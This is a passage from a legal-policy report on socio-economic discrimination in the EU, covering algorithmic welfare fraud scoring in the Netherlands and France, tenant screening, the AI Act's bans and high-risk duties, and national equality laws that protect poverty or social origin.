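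The College addressed this by examining the authority's methods as a whole. Its preliminary investigation came out on 15 September 2022 and covered 2014 to 2018, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022). The tax website Nextens reports that parents of foreign origin were eight times as likely to be suspected of fraud, and that the tax authority now has to prove in each complaint that it did not discriminate. This spares parents the hardest part of an indirect discrimination claim. However, the College's opinions are not binding, and the investigation did not decide any parent's case.

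A Dutch-born mother whose low income had raised her risk score gained much less from this finding. She could still seek compensation as a victim of the scandal, but the presumption of discrimination applied to people of foreign origin. Dutch policy has kept this focus. The subtitle of the College's guidance for public bodies, *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (January 2025), limits it to discrimination on grounds of race and nationality. The interior minister's letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (June 2025), also discusses risk profiling as a problem of race and nationality. A public body could follow the guidance fully without testing whether its score singles out people for being poor.

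### Rotterdam's welfare score

Rotterdam used a more intrusive model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to re-examine. In 2023, Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* published an analysis of the model itself. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including neighbourhood, living arrangements, command of Dutch and caseworkers' impressions of the person's appearance. It was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations, not all of which were chosen at random.

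The journalists changed one detail at a time in invented profiles to see how each change affected the score. Women, parents and people who struggled with Dutch were among those who scored higher.

Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that the model could lead to biased results, for instance because language can be a proxy for ethnic origin. The city suspended the model that year, and no court ruled on it. A recipient who spoke poor Dutch could have tried to bring an ethnic discrimination claim under the Racial Equality Directive, which covers social protection. A native speaker whose score rose because of his neighbourhood would have had to show that the neighbourhood was also a proxy for ethnic origin.

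### The French family benefits score

The best-documented system is in France, where the national family benefits fund, CNAF, oversees payments to 13.8 million households. These payments include family allowances, housing benefit, the minimum income benefit (RSA) and the *prime d'activité*, a supplement for people in low-paid work. CNAF has scored recipients since about 2010 and introduced a new model in January 2026. Its *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains the model and gives the weight of each input.

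The model estimates the risk that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. CNAF built it from 12,000 files that it had checked at random, of which 18% contained an overpayment of this size. Random selection avoids the distortion of using only files on people inspectors already suspected. CNAF also fixes the model's weights for several years, so new checks do not change them during that time.

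CNAF deliberately left out the recipient's sex, address and nationality, as well as earlier checks and behaviour such as phone calls to the benefits office. It also considered disability benefits but left them out because they did not improve the prediction enough. The remaining information is mostly about income, benefits and family life.

CNAF publishes an odds ratio for each input, the number by which that input multiplies the odds of a large overpayment. France has recently begun to fill in some income forms automatically, so CNAF uses separate sets of weights for the months before and after this change. The last column shows how many of the randomly checked households in each situation had a large overpayment.

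| Household's situation | Odds ratio before pre-filled forms | Odds ratio after | Share with a large overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No *prime d'activité* | 1 | 1 | 11% |
| *Prime d'activité* above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42% |
| Total benefits below €200 a month | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Total benefits of €200 to €1,400 a month | 1.5 | 1.8 | 21% |
| Total benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 | 33% |
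| No income | 1 | 1 | 15% |
| Income of at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |

Suppose Marta lived in France, earned slightly less than the minimum wage, and received €260 a month in *prime d'activité* as well as some housing benefit. Under the newer weights, her benefits would multiply her odds by 1.8 × 2.6, or about 4.7, and her income would not change them. A household with an income of twice the minimum wage, small benefits and no *prime d'activité* would have its odds multiplied by 0.4. If the two were otherwise alike, Marta's odds would be about 12 times as high, so if the better-off household had a 4% risk, hers would be about 33%.

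The score therefore concentrates on the working poor more than on people with no income. CNAF explains that households with no income have less to declare, so they make fewer mistakes than those with low, variable earnings.

In 2024, scores led to 166,000 checks. These were less than 1% of all CNAF's checks, most of which are automatic comparisons with other databases, but they included 46% of the checks inspectors carried out in person. Only 7% of the score-driven checks ended in a finding of fraud, and many of the rest concerned ordinary mistakes.

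Mistakes can also leave people with too little money. A quarter of the sums CNAF corrects are payments it owes to recipients, but the model predicts only overpayments, so it does not help find people who were underpaid. CNAF says that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. That is a reasonable explanation for the design, but it means that poor households bear most of the scrutiny.

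### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, 15 organisations led by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring. Ten more had joined them by January 2026, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). France's ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, has also told the court that the algorithm discriminates.

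The claimants rely on a French act of 2008 that protects people against discrimination because of particular vulnerability resulting from their economic situation, a ground that EU equality law lacks. In La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief to the court, they argue that raising people's scores because they receive RSA or *prime d'activité* is direct discrimination on this ground. CNAF answers that it needs the same information to calculate benefits. The claimants accept that use, but object when CNAF also uses information that entitles someone to help in deciding whom to investigate.

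The claimants' distinction is persuasive, but it does not settle whether the practice is justified. CNAF acknowledges that several inputs reflect economic circumstances, and says this is unavoidable because many benefits depend on income. It also says it has too few staff to check everyone and the score helps it find errors. A court could ask whether a random draw, or checking the largest payments, would work nearly as well. CNAF plans to compare its model with both methods now that inspectors are using it. Pre-filled forms are another alternative, since they prevent errors.

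The claimants also allege indirect discrimination, citing CNAF's own study of the 5% of households with the highest scores. People from outside the EU and lone parents, especially women, were over-represented in this group, although the model does not use sex or nationality. CNAF disputes that the study is reliable evidence of discrimination in the checks themselves. Its inspectors also consider other information and may depart from the list. But according to minutes from CNAF's ethics committee, quoted in the brief, inspectors check nearly all of the files in the top 1%.

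A separate question published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, cites analyses in which lone-parent families accounted for 36% of checks but only 16% of recipients. These figures are for an older version of the score.

Under EU equality law alone, the case would be much weaker. The Racial Equality Directive covers all these benefits as social protection or social advantages, but it does not cover discrimination based on nationality, and France tightly restricts statistics on ethnic origin. The claimants also cite Directive 79/7 on sex discrimination in state social security. That directive might cover a French disability benefit, but it excludes most family benefits. After *Smithson* and similar judgments, it probably excludes housing benefit, RSA and *prime d'activité* too.

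The claimants therefore also invoke the Charter, which binds a national authority only when it implements EU law. CNAF pays benefits under French law, but it must follow the GDPR when it processes recipients' data. The claimants may therefore be able to rely on the Charter's ban on discrimination based on property and social origin, although it is uncertain whether this link to EU law is strong enough.

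Their argument under the GDPR does not require a protected ground. They say that CNAF's score, like the credit score in *SCHUFA*, is itself an automated decision, because inspectors see the files in descending order of score. CNAF replies that a member of staff decides whether to open a check. But its own ethics committee's minutes from November 2025 record a "real risk" that a court would classify the process as an automated decision even though a person takes part (CNAF, 2025).

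La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in spring 2026 and wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice. As of the start of December 2026, the Conseil d'État does not appear to have ruled. A judgment based only on the French ground would not help claimants in countries without an equivalent ground, whereas a Court of Justice ruling on automated decisions would apply across the EU.

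### Income rules for housing

Public authorities can also exclude people from housing because of where their income comes from. Rohiniedevie Garib, a single mother of two, lived on social welfare in Tarwewijk, a district of Rotterdam. Her landlord wanted to renovate her flat for his own use and offered her another one nearby, but a Dutch law on inner-city problems required her to get a permit to move there. People who had lived in the Rotterdam region for less than six years could normally get a permit only if they had income from work, a pension or certain other sources. Welfare did not count, so the city refused her application in 2007.

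In *Garib v the Netherlands* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held by 12 votes to 5 that refusing Ms Garib a housing permit did not violate her freedom to choose where to live. It gave the Dutch authorities wide discretion over policy for struggling districts. It also took into account that the law applied only in designated areas, contained a hardship clause and left her free to live elsewhere in Rotterdam.

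The Court did not decide whether the rule discriminated against poor people, because Garib first raised that complaint before the Grand Chamber, which was too late. Some dissenting judges criticised the majority for paying too little attention to poverty and to her position as a single mother. A future claim under Article 14 of the European Convention therefore remains possible, but the outcome suggests that the Court would allow the state considerable discretion.

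The same facts could support a different claim under EU law. The Racial Equality Directive covers privately rented homes as well as social housing like that in *Slagelse*. A tenant refused under a work-income rule could therefore challenge the rule in the same way as the letting company's income threshold, if she had the statistics to support her claim.

### Tenant screening by private landlords

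A private landlord or letting agent may compare an applicant's income with the rent, obtain a credit report and buy a score that predicts missed payments. Poor applicants can fail at each stage. The score can also underestimate how likely people are to pay when benefits cover part of their rent.

Suppose a landlord uses software to reject applicants whose income is less than 2.5 times the rent. Marta earns €1,300 a month and applies for a flat at €800, of which housing benefit would cover €300. The software rejects her because her income is only 1.6 times the full rent. She would pass if it counted only the €500 she would have to pay herself, since her income is 2.6 times that amount.

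A similar complaint led to a settlement in the United States. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a public voucher that would cover much of her rent, but a landlord rejected her because of a low score from the company SafeRent. She and others argued that the score harmed Black and Hispanic applicants by relying too heavily on credit history and ignoring the value of vouchers. They also cited a Massachusetts ban on discrimination against people who receive housing assistance. SafeRent denied wrongdoing, but in 2024 it agreed to pay about $2.3 million and restrict its scoring of voucher holders for five years.

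Unless her country's law protected more grounds, Marta could bring an equality claim in the EU only if ignoring housing benefit put women or an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. If she could show such a disadvantage, the landlord might struggle to justify the practice, since the benefit clearly affects whether she can pay the rent. The 2023 consumer credit directive's ban on discrimination does not cover tenancies.

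If the landlord relies heavily on an automated score, the GDPR may let her contest the decision, as a borrower can, and point out the missing €300. But by the time anyone reviewed her application, the landlord might have rented the flat to someone else.

### Exploiting a social or economic situation

The AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(b) is the only one of these bans that refers directly to a person's "specific social or economic situation". It applies only if the AI system is intended to materially distort someone's behaviour, or does so, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The preamble gives people living in extreme poverty as an example of a vulnerable group. In its guidelines of February 2025, the Commission adds that temporary situations, such as unemployment or excessive debt, can count. It describes a system that finds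 people in desperate financial trouble in low-income postcodes and targets them with advertisements for predatory loans.

Most decisions about benefits and tenancies do not distort anyone's behaviour. A system that sends an inspector to Marta's home or rejects her application treats her badly without changing what she does. But a benefits office's chatbot could distort claimants' behaviour and cause serious loss if it identified those who urgently needed money and pushed them to give up valid appeals for a small immediate payment.

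Under the Commission's guidelines, a system that accidentally disadvantages poor people because of flawed training data does not automatically exploit their vulnerability. The ban on such exploitation therefore covers some of the worst ways to profit from poverty but leaves most ordinary scoring to other laws.

### Social scoring

The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) fits welfare scores better because it does not require a change in anyone's behaviour. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to worse treatment that either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. The ban applies to companies as well as public bodies.

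The Commission's guidelines include a similar example. A welfare agency could breach the ban by predicting fraud from information with no apparent relevance to it, such as a spouse's nationality, an internet connection or behaviour on social media. But it may use relevant data that it has lawfully collected for a legitimate check. According to the preamble, the ban should not affect lawful evaluations carried out for a specific purpose.

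A system like Rotterdam's, which used caseworkers' impressions of a person's appearance, would be vulnerable to such a challenge today. CNAF's score is harder to challenge because, although it covers up to two years and uses personal characteristics, the data come mainly from the benefits system in which CNAF uses them. An opponent would have to show that a check was unjustified or disproportionate. Repeated home visits to someone who has always filled in her forms correctly might meet that test, but a letter asking for two payslips probably would not.

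Income is relevant to a means-tested benefit and to a tenant's ability to pay, so authorities and landlords can usually explain why they used it. The ban is more useful against scores that combine income with unrelated signs of a person's background or way of life. It does not make poverty a protected ground, and no court has yet clarified how relevant a piece of data must be.

### High-risk systems and Article 27

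Systems that fall outside the bans may still be high-risk. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. A model that ranks people for housing assistance can easily fit that description. CNAF could argue that its score does none of these things, because it only selects files for a check and officials decide later whether to reclaim money. A court might reject that argument because the score's purpose is to find money to reclaim.

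CNAF's model may also fall outside the definition of AI, because it uses logistic regression, a long-established statistical method that adds up weighted inputs. The Commission's separate guidelines on what counts as AI exclude some uses of this method as basic data processing. If the model were excluded, neither the social scoring ban nor the high-risk duties would apply, however much the score affected people. A more complex model with the same inputs and results would be covered.

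Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must carry out the same Article 27 assessment as a bank. The assessment must cover the groups affected, the likely harm, how and how often the body will use the system, how staff will supervise it, how people can complain and what the body will do if something goes wrong. The body must send the results to the authority that supervises the system and publish a summary in an EU database.

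A serious assessment of a benefits score would compare how often the system selects households at different income levels for checks, and how often those checks find nothing wrong. It would also test whether random checks or clearer forms could achieve the same aim. Article 27 does not expressly require these comparisons or set a threshold for unacceptable unequal treatment. An office could report that its score mainly selects poor people for checks and continue to use it if no other law prohibited this.

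The rule also covers private organisations that provide public services, which can include social housing. Ordinary landlords have to carry out an assessment only if they use a high-risk credit-scoring system in their business. Software that uses other information to predict whether someone will be a "good tenant" may not count as credit scoring.

The high-risk duties start in December 2027 for new systems, but public authorities have until August 2030 to make older ones comply. CNAF introduced its current model in January 2026, so it may not have to carry out the assessment until more than four years after inspectors began using the scores.

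## National laws that forbid discrimination because of poverty or social origin

Twelve of the 27 member states name poverty, social background or something similar in their general equality law, and a thirteenth, Finland, can cover them through an open list of protected characteristics. The directives allow this because they set only minimum standards. A Belgian landlord who turns away a tenant for living on benefits can therefore lose in court, while a German landlord can lawfully refuse such a tenant unless the refusal also disadvantages a group that German law protects.

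### Counting the states

*A comparative analysis of non-discrimination law in Europe 2025* (Chopin and Germaine, 2026) sets out the protected grounds in all 27 states, generally as they stood on 1 January 2025. Its table lists a socio-economic ground for Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Denmark, France, Greece, Hungary, Lithuania, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain.

Roy and colleagues used the 2019 edition of the same survey and counted ten. The two countries added since are Spain, which passed a new equality law in 2022, and Denmark. The Danish act already covered social origin when Billund dismissed Karsten Kaltoft in 2010, so only Spain's addition reflects a change in the law.

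Finland's act ends its list with "other personal characteristics", and the government explained in its proposal for the act that "origin" includes societal origin. Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain have open lists as well as a named ground. Bulgaria's list is partly open because it includes grounds from other Bulgarian laws and from treaties Bulgaria has joined.

Two more states offer partial protection. Ireland protects people who receive housing assistance, and Estonia's act mentions social status, but only for labour relations. The table shows no socio-economic ground for the other twelve, which include Germany, Italy and Poland, three of the EU's five most populous countries.

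These figures cover only general equality laws, so they miss some protection at work. The labour codes of Portugal and Latvia, for instance, name social origin. The figures can also overstate a country's protection. Denmark's ground applies only in the labour market, so it does not protect tenants or borrowers.

Constitutions can fill some of the gaps. Portugal's constitution includes economic situation and social condition among its protected grounds, and Chopin and Germaine list Portugal among ten states where constitutional equality rules are considered to apply between private parties. But they doubt that constitutional rules alone would be enough to implement the EU directives. A tenant's claim against her landlord would be much less certain under such a rule than under a specific statute.

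### What the different wordings cover

| Wording | States | Whom it most clearly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Property or financial status | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Slovakia | People with little money now |
| Social origin | Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Hungary, Slovakia | People from a working-class or poor family |
| Social status, standing or condition | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece, Lithuania, Romania, Slovenia | People in a low social position, including by occupation |
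| Economic or socio-economic situation | Slovenia, Spain | People with little money now |
| Economic vulnerability | France | People in poverty or close to it |
| Education | Bulgaria, Croatia, Slovenia | People with few qualifications |

A person's social origin may not match their current wealth, so a case can depend on whether the law names social origin or poverty. A draft resolution of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, notes that social origin can have lasting effects, such as on a person's accent or professional contacts. An employer who rejects a lawyer for her working-class accent may therefore be discriminating because of social origin, however much she earns.

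Both rich and poor people can invoke "property" and "financial status", whereas the French wording protects only vulnerable people. This makes borderline cases difficult, since someone on a modest but steady wage may not be vulnerable enough to qualify.

### France: vulnerability resulting from economic situation

France made poverty a protected ground in June 2016, the country's 21st by the count of the anti-poverty organisation ATD Fourth World (2021). The equality act of 2008 now covers a "particular vulnerability" resulting from someone's economic situation, if it is apparent or known to the person who discriminates. Poverty is apparent to a receptionist who judges a patient by his clothes, and known to a bank that has a customer's payslips. A company whose model infers poverty from a customer's phone and shopping history could argue that nobody there knew she was poor. French law also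 protects place of residence, so a customer who gets a lower score because of her postcode may not have to prove that the company knew about her poverty.

The act applies to work, social protection, healthcare, education, and goods and services, including housing. Outside work, a business can justify even a direct difference in treatment if it pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. No such defence exists for ethnic origin. At work, an employer needs a genuine occupational requirement to justify one, but the Labour Code expressly permits measures that favour economically vulnerable people, such as a hiring scheme for the long-term unemployed.

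Victims can sue, and refusing someone a service on a listed ground can also be a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine. The equality body, the Défenseur des droits, cannot impose fines, but it investigates complaints, mediates and submits its opinion to courts, as it has done in the dispute over CNAF's benefits score.

Ringelheim and Ganty (2023), in *Anti-Discrimination Law and Economic Inequalities*, describe several cases in which the Défenseur des droits found discrimination because of economic vulnerability. A municipality refused to enrol Roma children in school because their parents lived in a slum and faced eviction. A school seated pupils whose parents owed it money at a separate canteen table and gave them different meals. A doctor refused to treat a patient who relied on state medical aid. The Roma families might also have had a claim under EU law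 based on ethnic origin, but the canteen pupils would have had no claim under EU law unless the practice put a protected group at a disadvantage.

### Belgium: wealth and social origin or condition

In 2021, ATD Fourth World described Belgium's general anti-discrimination act of 10 May 2007 as covering wealth and social origin. By 2025 the social origin ground was worded "social origin or condition", which makes it easier to include a person's present position as well as their family background.

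The act covers employment, social security, healthcare, and goods and services offered to the public, but only in areas of federal responsibility. The regions have legislated on residential leases since 2014, so a tenant may need to rely on a regional equality law instead.

Belgian law lets a landlord or business justify a direct distinction based on wealth if the distinction has a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. This defence is as broad as the one EU law allows for indirect discrimination. That is sensible for wealth, because without the defence a bank could not refuse a loan to someone with no income.

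Victims can claim compensation or ask a court to order the practice to stop. Unia, the main equality body, handles complaints and can go to court itself.

### Spain: socio-economic situation and an article on algorithms

Spain's Law 15/2022 prohibits discrimination based on "socio-economic situation" but does not define the term. Its list of protected grounds also includes birth and any other personal or social condition or circumstance, so a claimant will rarely lose because she relied on the wrong ground.

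The law has one of the widest scopes in the EU. It covers work, education, healthcare, social services, housing, and goods and services, and it expressly includes artificial intelligence. Its housing rules apply to estate agents and advertising portals as well as landlords, so a portal that hides better flats from people with low incomes could be liable.

Under Spanish law, a difference in treatment is lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate, necessary and proportionate way to achieve it. For insurance and related financial services, the difference must be proportionate to the purpose of the product and to the applicant's objective circumstances. A car insurer could probably defend a higher premium in a district with many thefts, but not a surcharge on customers who have no alternative. These rules give Spanish customers an argument against the price differences that EU law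 hardly regulates.

Under Article 23, public authorities must encourage mechanisms to reduce bias and make decision-making algorithms transparent and accountable, "where technically feasible". These mechanisms should cover the system's design and training data, and authorities should promote impact assessments to detect discriminatory bias. Public authorities and companies must both promote ethical and trustworthy AI. The article also provides for a quality label.

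Most of these duties are too vague to help someone who has been refused a flat. Article 23 does not require the landlord to carry out an impact assessment or entitle her to see one. She would do better to rely on the law's general ban on discrimination, which applies to software as well as to estate agents.

Courts can declare discriminatory acts void and award compensation. The law also created an independent equality authority and set administrative fines of €300 to €500,000.

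### Ireland: housing assistance and a delayed wider ground

Since 2016, Ireland's Equal Status Acts have protected tenants from discrimination on the housing assistance ground, which covers people who receive rent supplement, other housing assistance or social welfare payments. Under the main scheme, the Housing Assistance Payment, the local authority pays the landlord and the tenant contributes according to her income. A landlord who refuses to take part makes his flat unaffordable for her, even if he never mentions her income.

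The ground applies only to accommodation and related services, so a bank, employer or insurer may treat a welfare recipient worse than a wage earner without breaching it. People who let a room in their own home are also exempt.

Tenants bring complaints to the Workplace Relations Commission, a public tribunal that handles equality cases and employment disputes. In 2017 it awarded compensation to three tenants whose landlord had refused to take part in the payment scheme. The maximum award under the Equal Status Acts is currently €15,000, according to FLAC, a legal rights organisation. A draft government bill would raise it.

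Irish politicians have debated a wider ground for years. One proposed definition, which FLAC quotes, covers a "socially identifiable status of social or economic disadvantage" that could stem from poverty, homelessness, family background, where a person lives, or the amount or source of her income. A 2021 bill used narrower wording that excluded temporary disadvantage. In *Economic Inequality a Barrier to Realising Fundamental Rights*, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC), the country's equality body, asked parliament to remove that exclusion. Under the bill's wording, someone whose business failed last month might have had no protection until her poverty became lasting.

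The Irish government began reviewing its equality laws in 2021. The responsible minister told parliament that the review was considering socio-economic status as a new ground of discrimination (Oireachtas, 2024), but the draft bill that followed left it out.

Senator Chris Andrews proposed a separate bill in 2025. INOU (2025), an organisation that represents unemployed people, says it would have protected people against discrimination because of their accent, postcode or source of income. Senators from several parties supported the idea, but the government delayed the bill by 12 months, according to INOU's *Add the 10th Alliance at the Oireachtas* (2025). The government also wanted to assess how such a ground would affect small businesses. Chambers Ireland's *Request for Submission on Updates to Ireland’s Equality Legislation* welcomes the ground on behalf of business, but asks for clear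 definitions and practical examples.

In October 2025 a parliamentary committee recommended adding socio-economic status to the government's bill, one of 32 recommendations it made (Irish Legal News, *Oireachtas committee backs inclusion of socio-economic discrimination in equality bill*). IHREC's *Key Developments in Human Rights and Equality for Ireland* (2026), which covers the year to August 2026, calls progress on the bill "concerningly slow" and the socio-economic ground a key outstanding issue. By then Ireland was chairing the Council's negotiations on the stalled EU equality directive.

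### Ability to pay and source of income

Landlords and lenders may check whether someone can pay. In national cases, they lose when they reject a person who can.

Ringelheim and Ganty cite two Belgian judgments, from Namur in 2015 and Leuven in 2018, in which the courts found discrimination based on wealth. Private landlords had refused prospective tenants who could afford the rent because the tenants lived on social benefits.

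Suppose two people apply for a flat that rents for €600 a month. Each has an income of €1,700 a month, one from a warehouse job and the other from an invalidity pension. If the landlord rejects both because he requires an income of three times the rent, he is testing their ability to pay, and both fall €100 short. If he accepts the warehouse worker and rejects the pensioner, the amount of their income cannot explain his decision.

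A landlord's blanket refusal of people on benefits is hard to justify as necessary, even if some of them would be risky tenants. The landlord might argue that benefits are a less secure source of rent, since creditors in Belgium generally cannot seize minimum income benefits, which may make arrears harder to recover. But Belgian law also protects low wages from seizure, and an invalidity pension may last longer than a temporary job. A landlord who wants security could ask an applicant on benefits and an applicant with a job for the same deposit.

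The French decisions fit the same pattern. The doctor's patient had state medical aid to cover the treatment, so refusing him did not protect the doctor from an unpaid bill. The parents did owe the school money, but it could pursue them for it without separating their children from the other pupils.

Income thresholds are more difficult because they themselves distinguish people by wealth. The letting company with the €2,000 threshold refused 2,600 people, 1,600 of whom had at best an uncertain claim under EU law. Under a national ban on discrimination by wealth or economic situation, all 2,600 could ask the company to justify the threshold, and none would need statistics on ethnic origin.

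Many claimants would still lose, because courts will usually let landlords compare an applicant's income with the rent. Making socio-economic status a protected ground makes it easier to bring a claim, but it does not oblige a landlord to let to someone who cannot afford the rent.

### Complaint figures

Published complaint totals give only a rough idea of how often people use these laws. The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, received 165,011 complaints and requests for information in 2025, and 72% of the 40,698 mediations it completed ended in a settlement, according to its *Dossier de presse* (2026). But it also handles disputes with public services, children's rights and complaints about the police, so most of these cases may not involve discrimination.

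Belgium's Unia deals more specifically with discrimination. According to the Brussels Times' *Unia reports keep rising*, Unia received 7,577 reports in one year, up from 6,706 the year before, and opened 1,831 new cases. These figures combine all the grounds in Unia's remit, including wealth, disability and ethnic origin.

In a 2024 Eurostat survey, 5.9% of people aged 16 and over in the EU said they had experienced discrimination when looking for housing, according to CIJ Europe's *Discrimination in housing search more common among EU citizens* (2025). People at risk of poverty reported it more often. The survey records what people experienced as discrimination, whatever the reason and whether or not a court would agree.

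Few decided cases concern banking or insurance. Ringelheim and Ganty call the national case law on prejudice against poor people "nascent" and scarce, and their examples come from housing, schools and healthcare. However, in *Ireland can lead EU on equality*, IHREC's chief commissioner, Liam Herrick, writes that its helpline has received complaints of socio-economic discrimination by banks and insurers. The commission could not help these callers because Irish law does not prohibit discrimination on this ground. Cases may also be rare because customers are less likely to notice a slightly lower insurance score than an advertisement that excludes benefit recipients.

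In the Belgian, French and Irish cases above, a landlord, an official, a school or a doctor turned someone away. The clearest decided case on an automated system is the Finnish credit decision, where place of residence counted as a protected characteristic because Finland has an open list of such characteristics. The CNAF case could become the first major judgment on whether using a score to assess people discriminates on the basis of economic vulnerability.

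A 2026 Irish bill gives IHREC a legal basis for its role under the AI Act, which will let it request documents about high-risk systems. IHREC has raised concerns about the resources and technical expertise available for this work. Even with enough of both, it might discover from these documents that a bank's model penalises people for being poor and still be unable to bring a case under the Irish equality acts.

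### One model across several countries

Suppose a company uses the same software to let flats, price car insurance and select job applicants in five countries. The table shows how each country's rules on socio-economic discrimination would probably apply. It leaves out claims based on other grounds, such as sex or ethnic origin.

| Rule in the model | Belgium | France | Spain | Ireland | Germany |
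|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects tenants because they live on benefits | Unlawful if they can pay, unless justified | Needs justification: economic vulnerability | Needs justification: socio-economic situation | Prohibited: housing assistance | No ground |
| Charges more for car insurance in poor postcodes | Needs justification if it disadvantages people with little wealth | Needs justification: place of residence | Must be proportionate to the risk | No ground | No ground |
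| Marks down job applicants who live on benefits | Needs justification | Needs a genuine job requirement | Needs justification | No ground: housing assistance covers only accommodation | No ground |

National laws vary less on consumer credit, because the 2023 directive requires every member state to prohibit unjustified discrimination based on property or social origin. The differences between national laws matter most for tenancies, insurance and jobs.

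A company cannot avoid these national laws by running its software from Germany. A landlord who lets a flat in Brussels must follow the rules that apply there, wherever the software runs. An insurer that sells online from another member state might argue that a stricter national rule restricts its freedom to provide services, but preventing discrimination is a strong reason for such a rule.

The company could switch off the benefits rule only where national law requires this. The model would stay as selective as each country allows, but the company would have to maintain several versions and follow legal changes such as Ireland's bill. Alternatively, it could drop the rule everywhere and compare each applicant's total income with the rent. This is simpler and would also help tenants in Germany, but the company would still have to justify its income threshold in countries that forbid discrimination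 based on wealth or economic situation.

Whichever it chooses, the company needs to test the model separately in each country. Suppose 1,000 German and 200 Belgian applicants live on benefits and apply for flats they can afford. The model accepts 800 of the Germans (80%) but only 80 of the Belgians (40%), perhaps because it was trained mainly on German bank statements and misclassifies Belgian benefit payments as irregular income. In both countries, it accepts 80% of wage earners who can afford the rent. The combined acceptance rate for people on benefits is 73%, close to the 80% for wage earners, even though the rate in Belgium, where the law protects people on benefits, is half that for wage earners.

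A supplier's bias check under the AI Act may not reveal whether tenant-scoring software disadvantages people on benefits, because it is uncertain whether the Act covers bias on a ground that only national law protects. A Belgian landlord who buys such software should ask the supplier for its results for tenants on benefits and for a way to remove source of income from the score. If the supplier refuses, the landlord may have to defend rejecting a tenant without being able to explain the decision.

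## Whether the EU should protect socio-economic status

The case for protecting socio-economic status is strongest for people who could pay the rent, repay the loan or do the job, but are rejected because of their address, accent or benefit payments. It is weaker for people who cannot pay, because a ban on discrimination would not give them money. The EU would have to change its Treaties before it could protect people in every area of life. It could act much sooner in individual industries, as it did with the 2023 directive on consumer credit.

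### Stigma and inherited disadvantage

In *Banning discrimination on grounds of socioeconomic disadvantage*, De Schutter (2022) sets out the main arguments for a new ground. He wrote the report as the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty and uses "povertyism" to mean negative stereotypes about poor people.

He cites a French test in which employers received CVs with signs of poverty, such as an address in a temporary shelter. The net discrimination rate against these candidates was 30%. This rate is normally the share of cases in which employers preferred the candidate without signs of poverty, minus the share in which they preferred the poorer candidate.

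Prejudice in one area can lead to disadvantage in another. Dutch research cited by De Schutter found that teachers recommended lower levels of secondary school for children from low-income families than for better-off children with similar test results. The Dutch student grants agency DUO later gave vocational students higher risk scores than university students. A girl whose teacher underrated her at 12 because her parents were poor could therefore have ended up in vocational education and had her home inspected at 19.

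People may also perform worse when they expect others to look down on them. In an experiment in Uttar Pradesh, India, 321 low-caste and 321 high-caste pupils solved mazes. The low-caste pupils did significantly worse when the researchers announced everyone's caste. This is only indirect evidence about poor Europeans, because caste is more rigid than class in Europe, but it shows how a stereotype can lower people's performance and so appear to be true.

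Ringelheim and Ganty stress that socio-economic discrimination causes a harm that money does not repair. When a landlord rejects a tenant for living on benefits, she loses the flat and also learns that he thinks less of her. Some people avoid claiming benefits so that others will not see them as poor.

### What the six grounds miss

De Schutter distinguishes inequality between groups, such as men and women, from inequality between income levels. The existing grounds deal with the first kind and help with the second only where poverty and a protected ground overlap.

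Poverty and the protected characteristics overlap greatly but not completely. According to the European Commission's *The European Union's Anti-Poverty Strategy* (2026), 93 million people in the EU were at risk of poverty or social exclusion in 2025. The rate was 39% for people born outside the EU, compared with 20.9% for the whole population. But 43 million of the 93 million were men, who usually cannot argue that a rule against poor people puts their sex at a disadvantage.

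A new ground could also cover public services that exclude poor people even when no one is prejudiced against them. Ringelheim and Ganty describe a 2004 Belgian case in which the government had stopped printing the official journal, which publishes the country's laws, and put it online. Belgium's Constitutional Court found discrimination on the basis of wealth, because people without easy access to a computer could hardly read the law any more.

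In a 2019 case, the European Committee of Social Rights, which monitors a Council of Europe treaty on social rights, found that Finland had discriminated against children based on their parents' socio-economic status. Finland had limited publicly provided childcare to 20 hours a week if a parent was unemployed or on family leave, while other children could attend full-time. The Committee noted that the children who lost hours were among those who could benefit most from them. It did not need statistics on sex or ethnic origin to find discrimination.

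### Markets and the ability to pay

Businesses normally sell to whoever can pay. If a poor customer could bring a discrimination claim over any price she could not afford, courts would have to review prices across most of the economy.

De Schutter replies that the state must keep essentials such as water, healthcare and education affordable, by regulating companies or by guaranteeing people an adequate income. For other goods and services, he accepts that companies may charge, but not that they may turn away people who can pay. In Argentina, for example, a telephone company refused to install internet service for a resident of a poor area of Mar del Plata because it considered the area a "risk zone". The ombudsman of Buenos Aires found discrimination on the ground of "social position".

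His second reply works well against simple refusals. It is harder to apply to a lender that marks down applicants from poor postcodes, because the postcode may help predict whether they will repay.

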